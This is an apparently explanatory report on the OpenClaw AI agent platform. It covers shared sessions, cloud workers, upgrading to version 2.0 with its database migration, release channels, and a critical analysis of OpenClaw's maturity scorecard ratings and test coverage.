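A message that begins by mentioning a colleague goes to that person, and the agent does not reply. The agent reads the message as background on its next turn. A mention later in a request notifies the colleague while the agent continues with the request.

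OpenClaw added mentions in version 2026.9.2. At first, the list of mentions disappeared whenever OpenClaw restarted, and mentioning someone never gave them access to a conversation. The current version keeps the list through restarts. On Gateways with suitable roles, the creator or an administrator can now also give someone access to a session by mentioning them.

Removing a person from a session stops any work they have in progress there, but OpenClaw keeps the partial reply. The creator or an administrator can also share a session through a public link, which needs more care because anyone with the link can read existing and future messages without signing in. Readers see the text, shared images and summaries of the agent's steps, but not the full results of its tools. Turning the link off stops further reading, but people keep any copies they have already saved.

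All these controls organise work among people who already trust one another. OpenClaw states that they are "not security boundaries", because anyone who can operate an agent can make it do whatever that agent can do. The app hides the ownership controls until a second person is involved, so someone who uses OpenClaw alone doesn't see most of these controls.

### Where the work runs

A session normally runs on the same computer as the Gateway. It can also send its commands and file edits to another machine while the conversation stays where it was. The user picks the machine on the New session screen, and the chat looks the same in each case. OpenClaw's *Cloud Sessions* describes the options:

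| Place | Machine | Permission needed to send work there | If the machine disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | The computer running OpenClaw | None | All work stops until the Gateway returns |
| Paired device | Another computer the user owns | Write | The session waits, or the user continues on the Gateway |
| Cloud worker | A rented, temporary machine | Administrator | The next message can start a replacement after cleanup |

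A paired device suits someone with a spare Mac or a more powerful computer at home. The owner connects it with one command and must separately allow it to run sessions. By default, it can take one task per processor core. The user can let OpenClaw choose the least busy device.

Cloud workers take more preparation because an administrator first has to set up a profile for Crabbox, a plugin that rents machines from providers such as AWS and Hetzner. Until then, the app hides the cloud option. When someone starts a cloud session, the Gateway rents a machine and installs a fixed version of OpenClaw on it. According to OpenClaw, the Gateway then copies over the session's files and starts a restricted worker process, which runs the agent's cycle of model requests and tool calls. The Gateway discards the machine when the work is done.

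The worker sends each model request through the Gateway, so the provider's keys never reach the rented machine. The Gateway also keeps the conversation, the record of where the session has run and the most recently synchronised files. After each completed turn, eligible files go back to the Gateway, according to OpenClaw's *session lifecycle*. OpenClaw caps these transfers at 25,000 files and 256 MiB, which is enough for most code but not for a video project.

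OpenClaw keeps the conversation separate from the machine doing the work, so the conversation survives if a worker fails. A new worker can continue from the last saved files, though changes made since then may be lost. If a paired device goes offline, the user can wait for it or continue on the Gateway, but continuing discards anything the device had not yet sent back.

If a Gateway restart interrupts a task, OpenClaw does not automatically repeat the tool call that was running. This is safer because the call might already have sent an email or published a page. The user has to check what happened before asking the agent to continue.

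Rented machines cost money while they run, so an administrator can set them to shut down after a set idle time, such as two hours. OpenClaw saves the files before the shutdown, and the user then pays only to store the machine's saved image. The next message starts a replacement machine. OpenClaw also warns in the chat when a worker is running out of disk space, but work continues.

Renting a machine gives a task more computing power and keeps its commands off the user's computer. But a cloud worker cannot run for long without the Gateway, so the Gateway's computer still has to stay awake.

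## What happens to an existing installation when it is upgraded?

The upgrade to OpenClaw 2.0 has to carry over an existing user's conversations, scheduled jobs, sign-ins, plugins and settings. The biggest change is to how OpenClaw stores conversations. Older versions kept them in ordinary files, with an index called `sessions.json`. Version 2.0 keeps them in SQLite, a database that stores its data in a single file.

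OpenClaw's *Database schemas* describes one database for the whole Gateway and one for each agent. The databases first appeared in a test version at the end of May, but conversations moved into them only with the test versions of 2026.7.2. Because of the long release pause that summer, most users probably first saw this change in 2.0.

### From backup to clean-up

The first step is to stop the Gateway with `openclaw gateway stop`, then make a backup with `openclaw backup create --verify`. According to OpenClaw's *Versioned state, guarded upgrades*, the verification checks database snapshots against a hash, a short fingerprint of their contents, but doesn't check ordinary files this way. Conversations are still ordinary files before the move to 2.0, so it is worth also copying the whole `.openclaw` folder to another disk.

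The user then runs `openclaw update`, which works out how OpenClaw was installed, fetches the new version, runs Doctor and restarts the Gateway. Adding `--dry-run` previews the plan. Version 2.0 added more checks before the updater replaces anything, and if one fails, the old version still runs. But an upgrade from an older version starts with that version's updater, so the user may not get the full benefit of those checks until the next update.

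Doctor then converts the data. The official container image runs it automatically, but anyone who updates by hand has to run `openclaw doctor --fix` before restarting the Gateway. OpenClaw's *SQLite maintenance and session migration* describes the process for conversations. Doctor copies the transcripts into a temporary database and repairs the copies there, leaving the originals unchanged. It then writes the result to the agent's permanent database, verifies it, and moves the original files to an archive.

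During the conversion, the disk has to hold the original files, the temporary database and the new one, which can be larger than the files it replaces. OpenClaw gives no fixed figure for the space, memory or time this takes, so a user with a long history and a nearly full disk should clear some room first. If the conversion is interrupted, running Doctor again resumes it without importing anything twice.

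Scheduled jobs and credentials move too. According to OpenClaw's *Legacy state migration*, if an old job has the same ID as one already in the database, OpenClaw keeps the one in the database. If Doctor can't decrypt an old credential, the user has to sign in again. Doctor also archives messages still waiting in retired delivery queues, but never sends them, because an earlier attempt may have succeeded. A reminder stuck in one of those queues will not arrive unless someone finds and resends it.

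If a user restarted without converting old session files, the Gateway used to serve nothing and print the Doctor command instead of showing an empty history, according to an older copy of OpenClaw's *state and sessions*. The current Gateway converts the files itself at startup, but still stops if it can't read the old index.

To check the result, the user can run `openclaw doctor --session-sqlite inspect --session-sqlite-all-agents`, which reports what the databases hold. Most people will find it more useful to open a few old conversations, look through the scheduled jobs and send a message on each channel. A `historical_transcript_deferred` warning means that Doctor could not match an archived index to its record of the migration. If all the expected conversations are there, the user doesn't need to do anything about it.

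The last step, clean-up, is optional. The command `openclaw update cleanup --dry-run` lists the archived originals that OpenClaw could remove. Running it without `--dry-run` while the Gateway is stopped removes them.

### Where the way back closes

A user can easily abandon an upgrade until the new version converts the databases. After that, older versions will not open them, and the error message shows which version last wrote the database. Installing an older version does not convert the data back.

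That leaves three ways to run an older version:

- Restore a backup from before the update, which loses everything since. OpenClaw never restores over the live data.
- Point the older version at a separate, empty data folder. The converted data stays untouched, but the older version can't see it.
- Reverse the database changes by hand, which OpenClaw does not support and which can destroy data.

Rolling back by installing an earlier version through npm no longer works, although a copy of OpenClaw's *Updating* from before 2.0 tells users to do this. The earlier version will install, but the Gateway won't start. The newer updater blocks versions it can identify as too old for the databases.

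Clean-up also removes a way to undo the upgrade. OpenClaw's *v2026.8.2* warns that deleting the original files leaves the current history intact but permanently rules out rolling back to them. The user's own backup is then the only copy of the old files. Clean-up only frees disk space, so there is little reason to do it in the first few weeks, when the user might still discover that a conversation is missing.

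### Other changes that can catch people out

Several changes outside the database can also stop an upgrade or alter how a working installation behaves:

| Change | Whom it affects | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw retired some settings | People with older configurations | Run `openclaw doctor --fix` |
| An invalid configuration stops the Gateway instead of starting it with other settings | People who edit the file by hand | Correct the line that the error names |
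| Updates don't upgrade Node.js | People with an old version | Upgrade Node.js first |
| The update from 2026.7.1 needs a manual repair with pnpm 11 | People who installed through pnpm | Run `pnpm add -g openclaw@latest` once |
| A plugin update that asks for new capabilities waits for approval | Anyone with plugins | Review it; the old plugin keeps working |
| Agents can read other agents' conversations by default, from 2026.9.2 | People sharing a Gateway | Restrict access before upgrading |

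OpenClaw told users to convert retired settings before 18 September 2026. That date has passed, so anyone who upgrades an old configuration may now have to correct parts of it by hand.

Some other upgrades are now harder for people who waited. Current versions no longer import certain Microsoft Teams conversations and iMessage data from before June, or several kinds of Telegram data from before July. Anyone who still needs this data has to install 2026.9.5 first, run Doctor there, and then update to a current version.

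The last change in the table is the easiest to miss because nothing breaks. In version 2026.8.2, an agent's sessions could work with that agent's other sessions by default. Version 2026.9.2 extended this default to other agents' sessions, and OpenClaw warned that these include other users' transcripts. In a household where each person has an agent on the same Gateway, one person's agent may be able to search another's conversations after a routine update. The owner can restrict this access in the settings, but OpenClaw says people who don't trust each other need separate Gateways.

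### What went wrong after 30 August

The fixes in later versions, some of them with issue numbers from the project's tracker, give a fair picture of how upgrades failed:

| What happened | Cause | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| npm updates could fail or roll back although the new version was valid | The user had set npm to ignore installation scripts (issue 134177) | 2026.8.2 |
| An update could claim success with conversations still unconverted | The updater did not stop for an incomplete migration | 2026.8.2 |
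| A plugin waiting for approval got in the way of a restart | The update did not handle the missing approval clearly (issue 134156) | 2026.8.2 |
| The Gateway could not start | Malformed scheduled jobs from an older version | 2026.9.1 |
| The conversion of transcripts stopped | Old files repeated events that were already there | 2026.9.1 |
| Replies stopped on Telegram, WhatsApp, Matrix or Feishu | Older channel plugins did not work properly with the updated Gateway | 2026.9.1 |
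| An update started by the agent could die partway | It ran inside the Gateway that it had to stop | 2026.9.1 |

The fault with replies may have been the most widespread, since OpenClaw credits ten people on that fix and only one or two on most others in the release. An update could finish normally and the agent would then stop replying.

Version 2026.8.2 recovered valid scheduled jobs that had gone wrong in the migration. In 2026.9.1, Doctor began to quarantine malformed jobs so that the rest could run, and to record which jobs it had quarantined and why. This is much better than a Gateway that won't start, but a quarantined job doesn't run, and its owner has to notice that it isn't running.

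Since 2026.8.2, the updater can restart a stopped Gateway after a failure if it can confirm that the installed version is safe. In 2026.9.1, if Doctor rejects an npm update, OpenClaw restores the previous version but leaves the Gateway stopped for inspection. This protects the data, but nothing scheduled will run until someone restarts the Gateway. OpenClaw can also offer its triage process after a failed update, but the investigating agent isn't allowed to retry the update.

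Some upgrade problems remained. The notes for 2026.9.2 list a Discord upgrade report, issue 138342, as unresolved. OpenClaw's *v2026.9.3* opens with the promise that "updates recover cleanly", but the team was still fixing the updater in November. In 2026.11.3 it corrected a fault in which some updates did not recognise their own maintenance lock, which keeps other processes away from the data.

These lists show that 2.0 broke some working installations despite the long wait for its release, although the first repairs came quickly. The lists can't show what share of upgrades failed.

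### Choosing a release channel

OpenClaw publishes updates through four release channels (no relation to the messaging channels). OpenClaw's *Release channels* sets them out:

| Release channel | What the user gets | Whom it suits |
|---|---|---|
| stable | The newest regular release | Most people |
| extended-stable | An older monthly version with later fixes added | People who want few changes and will update by hand |
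| beta | The newest test version, or the stable one if that is newer | People who can put up with faults and report them |
| dev | The code as developers are changing it | Contributors and experimenters, but nobody who relies on the Gateway |

Maintainers publish most stable versions to the beta channel first, but they can also publish straight to stable. The command `openclaw update --channel extended-stable` switches an installation to the extended-stable channel and saves the choice.

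In the older copy of *Updating*, automatic updates were off by default. When they were turned on, a stable installation waited six hours after a release and then up to twelve more, so that installations didn't all update at once. Beta installations checked every hour and updated immediately. Extended-stable never installs updates automatically and only notifies the user that one exists.

### How extended-stable works

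OpenClaw's *On the Road to LTS* announced the extended-stable channel together with the scorecard. Each month has its own line, which starts at YYYY.M.33, and each later set of fixes adds one to the last number. Regular releases use only 1 to 32, so the last number identifies the channel. The first extended-stable release, 2026.6.33, is version 2026.6.11 with security and reliability fixes backported from later releases. OpenClaw supports each line for at least a month and until the next one comes out.

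The updater installs the exact version that the channel names. If the information about that version is missing or inconsistent, the update fails instead of installing the newest stable version. Official plugins normally move to the matching version, while plugins from other developers stay as they are.

The June line came before 2.0 and its conversion, and the September line came after. OpenClaw released 2026.9.37, part of the September line, on 10 November. Its release notes, as reproduced by Releasebot, describe it as the software from the end of September with later fixes and a few additions, such as support for new models, so it includes 2.0. But the maintainers made a special decision to release it from "a retired maintenance line", so the September line was no longer current. Under the monthly schedule, an October line starting at 2026.10.33 should have replaced it, and a November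 line may have followed. Either would also include 2.0.

A month is very short beside what "long-term support" usually means. Ubuntu, a version of Linux, gives its long-term releases five years of standard maintenance. Even among fast-moving projects a month is brief: the forum software Discourse was still supporting its January 2026 version in August, when that version entered its last month. Long-term releases also tend to overlap, so that users can choose when to move. OpenClaw promises no overlap, and a user who wants to stay supported has to move as soon as the next line appears. OpenClaw calls extended-stable a step towards long-term support, which is a fair description. (The scorecard's long-term-support label is a separate matter.)

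### A family that relies on daily reminders

Suppose a family has a Gateway at home that sends daily Telegram reminders about homework, rubbish collection and a child's medicine. The family needs the scheduler, Telegram and the model to keep working, and cares little about new features. Should they run the newest release or extended-stable?

The main argument for extended-stable is that other people find the faults first. Someone who went straight from the July line to the September line would have avoided the weeks in which updates could damage scheduled jobs or stop Telegram messages. The stable releases from 2026.9.1 to 2026.9.3 together contained more than 4,000 pull requests. The family would still receive those changes, but in one planned step and after several rounds of repairs. Updates between these steps are small. For example, 2026.9.37 contained 28 pull requests.

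But fixes can arrive late or not at all. Version 2026.11.3 came out on the same day as 2026.9.37 and included two scheduler fixes not listed for the September release. One stopped a storage failure from shutting down the Gateway. The other corrected jobs that had started as one-off tasks and later became recurring, such as a reminder that a parent sets for one day and then changes to every day. The September code may not have had these faults, but the family couldn't easily tell.

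They also have to install updates themselves. If they forget, the installation loses support after about a month, and an agent with access to the family's messages stops getting security fixes.

Extended-stable is the better choice if one person will look after the installation. Once a month, when no reminder is due, that person should make a backup, update, check the list of jobs and send a test reminder. If nobody will do this, the stable channel with automatic updates is safer, even though an update may occasionally stop the reminders without warning. Either way, someone should also set a phone alarm for the medicine.

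The family should choose between stable and extended-stable before installing the newest stable release. Switching to extended-stable afterward usually means going back to an older version, and the updater will block the downgrade if the newer version has already changed the databases. The family would then have to wait for a monthly line recent enough to open them.

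## How does OpenClaw decide which features are ready for production?

The choice of release channel determines how often the software changes. To judge which features are dependable enough for a job like the family's reminders, users can check the ratings in OpenClaw's maturity scorecard. The announcement was online by 30 July 2026, but an early version of the scorecard was already in the documentation in June.

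The ratings are mostly judgements. People at the project decide how reliable and how complete each part of OpenClaw is, and the scorecard averages their scores. OpenClaw also publishes the results of automated tests, but those results don't count toward the score.

### From a product area to a single capability

OpenClaw's *Maturity scorecard* divides the product into 50 "surfaces", such as the Control UI, Telegram and the iPhone app. Of these, 15 are core parts, 14 are platforms, 12 are channels and 9 are model providers and tools. The surfaces are divided into 280 smaller areas, and each area into individual capabilities. The last full test run, in September, listed 2,028 capabilities.

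The Control UI, for example, has six areas. One of them, Configuration, has five capabilities, while the area for chat conversations has 20.

Every surface has a level. OpenClaw's *Maturity taxonomy* defines six of them and lists what a surface needs to reach each one:

| Level | What it means | What a surface needs |
|---|---|---|
| M0 Planned | The direction is known, but users have no supported way to try it | A design issue, an owner and a target |
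| M1 Experimental | It exists, with caveats, special settings or steps meant for maintainers | A maintainer can run it from the current code |
| M2 Alpha | Real users can try it but should expect breaking changes and gaps | Documented setup, basic tests, known caveats and at least one proof in a real environment |
| M3 Beta | The main workflow is public and usable, with limited caveats | Installation and update guides, regression tests, a support guide and successful tests across the expected environments |
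| M4 Stable | The recommended path for normal users | A release gate, a troubleshooting path, broad documentation and repeated real-world proof |
| M5 Clawesome | Polished, and competitive with the best comparable product | Everything for Stable, plus a pass from representative users |

A regression is a fault in something that used to work, and a release gate is a check that can block a release. Seven surfaces are at M4, and none has reached M5.

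Surfaces also have percentage scores for quality and completeness. Scores under 50% fall in the Experimental band. The Alpha band starts at 50%, Beta at 70%, Stable at 80% and Clawesome at 95%. The bands have the same names as the levels, which is confusing because a surface's level and its score bands can differ. Discord, for instance, is at the Stable level, but its quality score of 73% is in the Beta band.

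The last column, support, counts the areas that OpenClaw marks for long-term support. These include all five of Telegram's areas and six of the command line's seven. It is unclear what the mark gives users today, because the closest thing to long-term support in OpenClaw's *Release policy* is the extended-stable channel.

### How the 68% comes about

The overall maturity score is 68%, the mean of 65% for quality and 71% for completeness. Both appear to be unweighted averages over the surfaces, since the 50 published scores average 65.0 for quality and just under 71.5 for completeness.

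Every surface therefore counts equally toward the overall score, so the Apple Watch companion affects it as much as the Gateway, which everything else depends on. If each area counted equally instead, the quality score would be about 66.5%.

A surface's score is the mean of its areas' scores. In the Control UI, the browser interface, chat conversations and the operator console each have a quality score of 79, while voice, browser access and configuration each have 68. The mean is 73.5, which rounds to the published 74. Areas also count equally regardless of size, so the five configuration capabilities together weigh as much as the 20 for chat.

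Someone deciding whether to rely on Telegram should ignore the overall score and look at the Telegram row, then the areas within it. The overall score doesn't mean that 68% of OpenClaw's features are ready, or that the agent succeeds 68% of the time.

### Who sets the scores

When OpenClaw announced the scorecard, it said the ratings draw on open GitHub issues, comparisons with similar services, and human judgment. It didn't explain how much each one counts.

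The project's scoring instructions are written as a skill that a coding agent such as Codex can follow, and a June copy is available as OpenClaw's *claw-score*. The rater reads the surface's entry in the taxonomy and a guide to what a complete version would include, then looks for evidence in the public documentation, code and tests. A score should change only if the project can publicly show evidence for the change, with private details removed if necessary. For subjective changes, the rater should make "the smallest defensible edit" and say where the evidence is.

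An agent could therefore draft a score, though OpenClaw says humans reviewed the published ones. The main instructions don't mention GitHub issues or similar services. Perhaps the process changed between June and the announcement, or the guides for individual surfaces include those inputs.

The instructions separate three measures:

- Completeness is how much of the expected job a user can do, including setup, normal use, checking on progress and recovering from a failure.
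- Quality is how reliable, safe and maintainable the feature is, and how confident the project can be that changes won't break it.
- Coverage is how much of the feature the project has evidence of exercising, mainly through tests.

For example, raters assessing how a new browser pairs with the Gateway should lower completeness if users could not revoke a lost laptop's access, and quality if approvals often failed. If pairing worked well but had no automated test, they should lower only coverage, because their instructions rule out lowering completeness for thin testing.

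The scorecard separates quality from coverage, which is a sensible way to stop one weakness from counting several times. But a rater probably can't be confident that changes won't break a feature without looking at its tests, so quality and coverage can't be as separate as the scorecard makes them.

The support marks also depend on judgement. According to the instructions, score thresholds determine them, but a person can override them. The overrides seem to matter a good deal, since Slack and WhatsApp both score 66 for quality and 78 for completeness, yet all of Slack's areas have the mark and none of WhatsApp's do.

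### What the tests have covered

Every capability on the list has an identifier, and each automated test scenario lists the identifiers it exercises. According to OpenClaw's *Canonical scenario coverage*, this mapping shows only which tests exist. The proof is a separate record of which scenarios ran, on which channel and with what result, and tests that haven't been run don't count toward coverage.

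OpenClaw has published results from at least three runs against the full list. The June and August figures come from OpenClaw's *Maturity scorecard* as it stood in June and from OpenClaw's *Maturity scorecard* after its August refresh:

| | 23 June | 2 August | 24 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | 96 | 279 | 430 |
| Passed | 88 | 218 | 344 |
| Failed | 6 | 5 | 28 |
| Blocked | 2 | 49 | 51 |
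| Skipped | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Capabilities covered | 20 of 1,675 (1.2%) | 133 of 2,002 (6.6%) | 424 of 2,028 (20.9%) |
| Areas fully covered | 0 of 281 | 6 of 281 | 21 of 280 |

Four weeks before 2.0 came out, the tests covered about one capability in fifteen. By late September they covered one in five, which is fast progress. In that run, 92% of the checks with a pass or fail result passed, so the bigger weakness was the number of capabilities with no test result.

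The figures probably understate how much testing OpenClaw does, because a test counts only if someone has linked it to a capability on this list. OpenClaw describes the covered areas as "exercised", so a failed check might also count as coverage, which would make the figures slightly too favorable.

Its goal is to keep end-to-end coverage above 90% for stable features. An end-to-end test follows a whole job from start to finish, as a user would. In September, the seven surfaces at the Stable level were a long way from that:

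| Stable surface | Capabilities covered in September |
|---|---|
| Command line | 23 of 43 |
| Gateway runtime | 54 of 111 |
| Discord | 6 of 39 |
| Gateway on a Mac | 0 of 41 |
| Gateway on Linux | 0 of 23 |
| iPhone and iPad app | 0 of 14 |
| Android app | 0 of 10 |
| Total | 83 of 281 (30%) |

A zero means that the run produced no evidence about the Android app. People may still have used it and found it reliable.

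The text interface in the terminal was the only surface with full coverage in September, with 33 of 33 capabilities. It is rated Alpha, with a quality score of 59. The score was also 59 in August, when coverage was zero, so a complete set of tests didn't change it.

The Control UI shows the same thing on a smaller scale:

| Control UI area | Quality | Capabilities covered in September |
|---|---|---|
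| Operator console | 79 | 10 of 12 |
| Browser interface | 79 | 5 of 12 |
| Chat conversations | 79 | 2 of 20 |
| Configuration | 68 | 5 of 5 |
| Browser access and trust | 68 | 4 of 5 |
| Real-time voice | 68 | 0 of 5 |

The tests covered 26 of 59 capabilities, up from 2 in August. But the chat, which is what most people open the app for, had one of the highest quality scores despite having almost no coverage, while configuration had full coverage and a lower score. There may be good reasons for this, such as known faults in the configuration pages, but the scorecard doesn't include them.

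Even full coverage would not show whether the agent does a job well. Some of OpenClaw's test scenarios can run with a simulated model, which is a reasonable way to check that a message arrives or a tool runs, but can't show whether a real model would choose the right tool. The OpenClaw Foundation measures task performance separately with ShellBench, a benchmark of 100 everyday tasks that gives agents short requests and realistic collections of emails, spreadsheets and receipts. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that even agents running on the leading models failed to fully complete about four tasks in ten. A surface can therefore deserve its Stable rating and still deliver wrong answers.

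### Why coverage is now "Unscored"

In late November, the scorecard listed coverage for every surface as "Unscored", although the September results were still at the bottom of the page.

OpenClaw labels those results "taxonomy identity mismatch" and says they don't count toward current coverage. This probably means someone changed the list of capabilities after the run, so the old results no longer match it. The September run included an area called Background Tasks and Flows, with 14 capabilities. The November taxonomy replaces it with an area called Background Work, which has four capabilities.

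Refusing to count results from a different list is technically correct, but most of the list seems to have stayed the same, and two months later no newer run had replaced the old one. In August, anyone looking up the Android app could see 0% coverage beside its Stable rating. By November, they had to scroll to the end and add up the areas. "Unscored" also wrongly suggests that nobody ran the tests, and it hides both the progress since June and the gaps.

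### Do the ratings hold together?

The ratings contradict each other most clearly for the Windows app. It is at the Beta level, which means the main workflow is usable, but it scores 19% for quality and 21% for completeness. Under OpenClaw's scoring instructions, a completeness score that low means only fragments of the feature exist.

In the August version of the scorecard, the Windows app was at Planned with the same 19% and 21%, so it looks as if someone raised its level without updating the scores. The Linux app also started at Planned with 19% and 21%, but it received new scores of 71% and 76% when it moved to Beta. If the Windows app had those scores too, the overall maturity score would be 69%, one point higher.

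Mistakes like this can happen because OpenClaw keeps levels and scores in separate files, and nothing seems to force them to agree. Keeping them apart has some justification, because a level depends partly on what the project is prepared to recommend and fix, which a percentage doesn't capture.

OpenClaw's published reasons for the levels vary in usefulness. To move the Control UI beyond Beta, OpenClaw wants results from several browsers and from phones that run the page as an installed app. For scheduled jobs and other automation, it wants proof of unattended delivery, recovery and visible failures. For the Gateway's Stable level, however, it cites only broad and current documentation, even though Stable is also supposed to require a release gate and repeated real-world proof.

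Readers also can't tell from the scorecard how anyone arrived at a number. It has a field for the decision behind each level and score, but every entry reads "Unknown (not recorded)". That includes the entry for the iPhone app, which rose from Experimental in June to Stable by August while its coverage stayed at zero. The scores are in a file in OpenClaw's public code, so the file's history should show when each one changed, but few users will look there.

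The scores are also much less precise than they look. Across seven of the eight core surfaces at the Beta level, all 49 areas have a completeness score of 79, while 27 have a quality score of 79 and the other 22 have 68. Raters would be unlikely to produce this pattern if they had assessed each area independently. They more likely chose a band for each area and then filled in a standard number, since 79 is the highest whole number in the Beta band and 68 is near the top of Alpha. If so, plugins score 72 and the Control UI scores 74 only because a larger share of the plugin areas received the lower quality score.

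Another reason for caution is that the scores for the parts rebuilt in 2.0 have not changed. The browser app scored 74 for quality and 79 for completeness in June, before the rebuild, and had the same scores in November. Onboarding and sign-in have also stayed at 75 and 89 since the June version of OpenClaw's *Maturity taxonomy*. It is much more likely that nobody scored these parts again than that new features and new faults cancelled out exactly. The rule about making the smallest defensible edit may also encourage raters to leave a number alone.

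But raters do sometimes revise scores, including downwards. In June, the Gateway's area for roles and permissions had five capabilities, scores of 75 and 89, and the support mark. By November it had 11 capabilities, scores of 70 and 72, and no mark. Scores should fall when a feature grows faster than the work needed to make it dependable.

### The case for publishing them anyway

OpenClaw mainly argues that users need help choosing features for important work. It says that an area does not become ready "just because the implementation exists", a useful warning about a product that grew so quickly. Maintainers also use the ratings to label and prioritize faults in mature features. Bug reports about Stable features should therefore get faster attention, though OpenClaw hasn't published figures on whether they do.

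The 90% coverage figure is a goal to reach over time, and OpenClaw states openly that coverage isn't part of the score. Including it now would lower the score sharply, mostly because the work of linking tests to capabilities is recent, and would give readers little information about which features work. But OpenClaw could easily print the September figure beside the 68%, with its date and a note about the changed list.

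OpenClaw also deserves credit for publishing evidence that makes it look bad. In June it reported 1% coverage near the top of the scorecard, and the weaknesses described here are visible only because it publishes so much detail.

OpenAI takes a simpler approach with Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI's *Feature Maturity* has four labels and no scores:

| Codex label | OpenAI's advice |
|---|---|
| Under development | Don't use it |
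| Experimental | Use it at your own risk; OpenAI may change or remove it |
| Beta | Fine for most trials; expect small changes |
| Stable | Safe for production use |

OpenAI's labels are easier to act on. Unlike OpenClaw's definition, OpenAI's Stable label also means that a feature should keep behaving the same way and that OpenAI will normally give notice through a deprecation process before removing it. But OpenAI provides no evidence with its labels.

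OpenAI's labels are probably better for a newcomer, while OpenClaw's detail is probably better for someone who plans to depend on a feature. For example, the family with the daily reminders could see that the September tests covered 12 of the 22 capabilities for scheduled jobs, but not the only capability listed for routing and delivering Telegram messages.

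## Which features are rated ready, and which setup follows from the ratings?

On 24 November 2026, OpenClaw's ratings page listed seven of its 50 surfaces as Stable, 24 as Beta, 16 as Alpha and three as Experimental. The Stable ones are the command line, the Gateway, the Mac and Linux computers that run it, Discord, and the iPhone and Android apps. The ratings may be older than November, because the page gives 19 September as its last update. The project has released several versions since then, including *v2026.10.1*, which changed chat, the native apps and automations.

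### What a new user will meet

These are the ratings for the parts newcomers are most likely to use. The last column shows how many areas OpenClaw marks for long-term support.

| Surface | Level | Quality | Completeness | Supported areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command line | Stable | 83 | 90 | 6 of 7 |
| Gateway | Stable | 80 | 88 | 11 of 13 |
| Gateway on Linux | Stable | 75 | 89 | 4 of 5 |
| Gateway on a Mac | Stable | 74 | 88 | None |
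| iPhone and Android apps | Stable | 80 | 80 | None |
| Discord | Stable | 73 | 87 | 4 of 6 |
| Browser app | Beta | 74 | 79 | None |
| Scheduled jobs and other automation | Beta | 72 | 79 | None |
| OpenAI models | Beta | 74 | 79 | 3 of 5 |
| Anthropic models | Beta | 71 | 78 | None |
| Google models | Beta | 66 | 78 | None |
| Telegram | Beta | 68 | 78 | 5 of 5 |
| Slack | Beta | 66 | 78 | 5 of 5 |
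| WhatsApp, iMessage | Beta | 66 | 78 | None |
| Windows through WSL | Beta | 69 | 79 | 5 of 6 |
| Local models | Alpha | 61 | 68 | None |
| Signal | Alpha | 59 | 66 | None |
| Native Windows | Alpha | 58 | 66 | 1 of 4 |

Nobody can build a working agent from Stable parts alone, because every setup needs a model and the agent runtime, the code that passes requests and tool calls between the model and the Gateway. All the provider surfaces for models are Beta or Alpha. OpenClaw rates the runtime Beta, with 78 for quality and 79 for completeness, because providers change their behaviour weekly and each release needs new proof.

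The rebuilt browser app is also rated Beta, and none of its six areas has long-term support. Onboarding, one area of the command line, is marked as having long-term support and scores 75 for quality and 89 for completeness. Both ratings are unchanged since before the rebuild.

Updates and upgrades also score 75 and 89 and have the support mark. The September tests covered all five of their capabilities, but the team was still fixing the updater in November.

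Only Telegram and Slack have long-term support in every area. Another 14 surfaces have it in some areas, and 34 have none, including three of the seven Stable ones. OpenAI is the only model provider with any support marks. It donates to the project and employs Steinberger, so the maintainers may simply know its models best.

OpenClaw's reasons for its ratings are often more useful than the scores. WhatsApp scores only two points below Telegram for quality, but it depends on Baileys, an outside library whose connections OpenClaw considers volatile. Signal needs better proof that it installs and reconnects properly, which matters a lot for an agent that sends alerts while nobody is watching. Discord's Stable rating is a poor guide to voice calls, because voice has the same scores as the rest of Discord even though OpenClaw's own note recommends rating it separately as Beta or Alpha.

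### What changed between June and November

Apart from some new names, 42 of the 50 surfaces had the same level and scores in November as in OpenClaw's June scorecard. These eight changed (quality first, then completeness):

| Surface | June | November |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone and iPad app | Experimental, 41 and 44 | Stable, 80 and 80 |
| Android app | Alpha, 59 and 66 | Stable, 80 and 80 |
| Linux companion app | Planned, 19 and 21 | Beta, 71 and 76 |
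| Windows app | Planned, 19 and 21 | Beta, 19 and 21 |
| Gateway | Stable, 81 and 89 | Stable, 80 and 88 |
| Sessions and memory | Beta, 77 and 79 | Beta, 75 and 76 |
| Containers, later including cloud workers | Beta, 71 and 79 | Beta, 67 and 71 |
| Connections to outside apps | Alpha, 54 and 53 | Alpha, 53 and 51 |

Over the same period, the overall quality score rose from 63% to 65%. The whole rise came from the iPhone, Android and Linux apps, which together added about 2.2 points, while the four surfaces whose scores fell took away about 0.2. The higher score therefore doesn't mean that the Gateway, the browser app or any messaging channel became more reliable.

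OpenClaw supports its rating of the iPhone app by citing the App Store release, documentation for push notifications, and instructions that treat it as a normal app for users. For the Android app, it cites a Google Play release and maintained documentation. These are good reasons to stop calling the apps Experimental or Alpha, because ordinary people can now install them. But a Stable rating also requires a release gate and repeated real-world proof. OpenClaw cites neither, and its tests had not covered either app by September.

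The scores don't add much evidence. All seven areas of each app score exactly 80 for both quality and completeness, so someone probably filled in the minimum for the Stable band. According to OpenClaw, both apps already had these scores in early August, so the scores can't be a result of the new pairing process in 2.0.

The Linux app's lower rating is more convincing. OpenClaw lists what the app can do, such as setting up a local or remote Gateway and managing the background service, and notes that it lacks media capture and some ways of recovering from failures. The app's area scores range from 61 to 84, which suggests that someone assessed each area separately. However, the September tests covered none of the app's 26 capabilities.

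Two of the ratings that fell are for features that 2.0 expanded. The surface for containers (isolated packages for running software) now includes cloud workers, and OpenClaw considers their recovery and placement less mature than running a container locally. This matters for anyone interested in the shared cloud sessions described in the release post.

Ratings for sessions and memory also fell after early August. The memory area dropped from 79 for both quality and completeness in OpenClaw's June taxonomy to 74 and 72, respectively. OpenClaw doesn't give a reason, but 2.0 moved conversations into a new database, so more caution about this surface seems sensible.

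### The school-email agent, part by part

OpenClaw offers the school-email agent as an example of a simple workflow: "It uses one inbox, looks for a few important things." In terms of the scorecard, though, the job needs at least seven parts. The table compares a Mac using an OpenAI model with native Windows using a local model:

| What the job needs | Mac and OpenAI | Native Windows and a local model |
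|---|---|---|
| A computer that keeps the Gateway running | Stable, 74 and 88 | Alpha, 58 and 66 |
| The Gateway | Stable, 80 and 88 | The same |
| The agent runtime | Beta, 78 and 79 | The same |
| A model to read the emails | Beta, 74 and 79 | Alpha, 61 and 68 |
| A schedule for checking the inbox | Beta, 79 and 79 | The same |
| Access to the mailbox | No rating | No rating |
| Telegram | Beta, 68 and 78 | The same |

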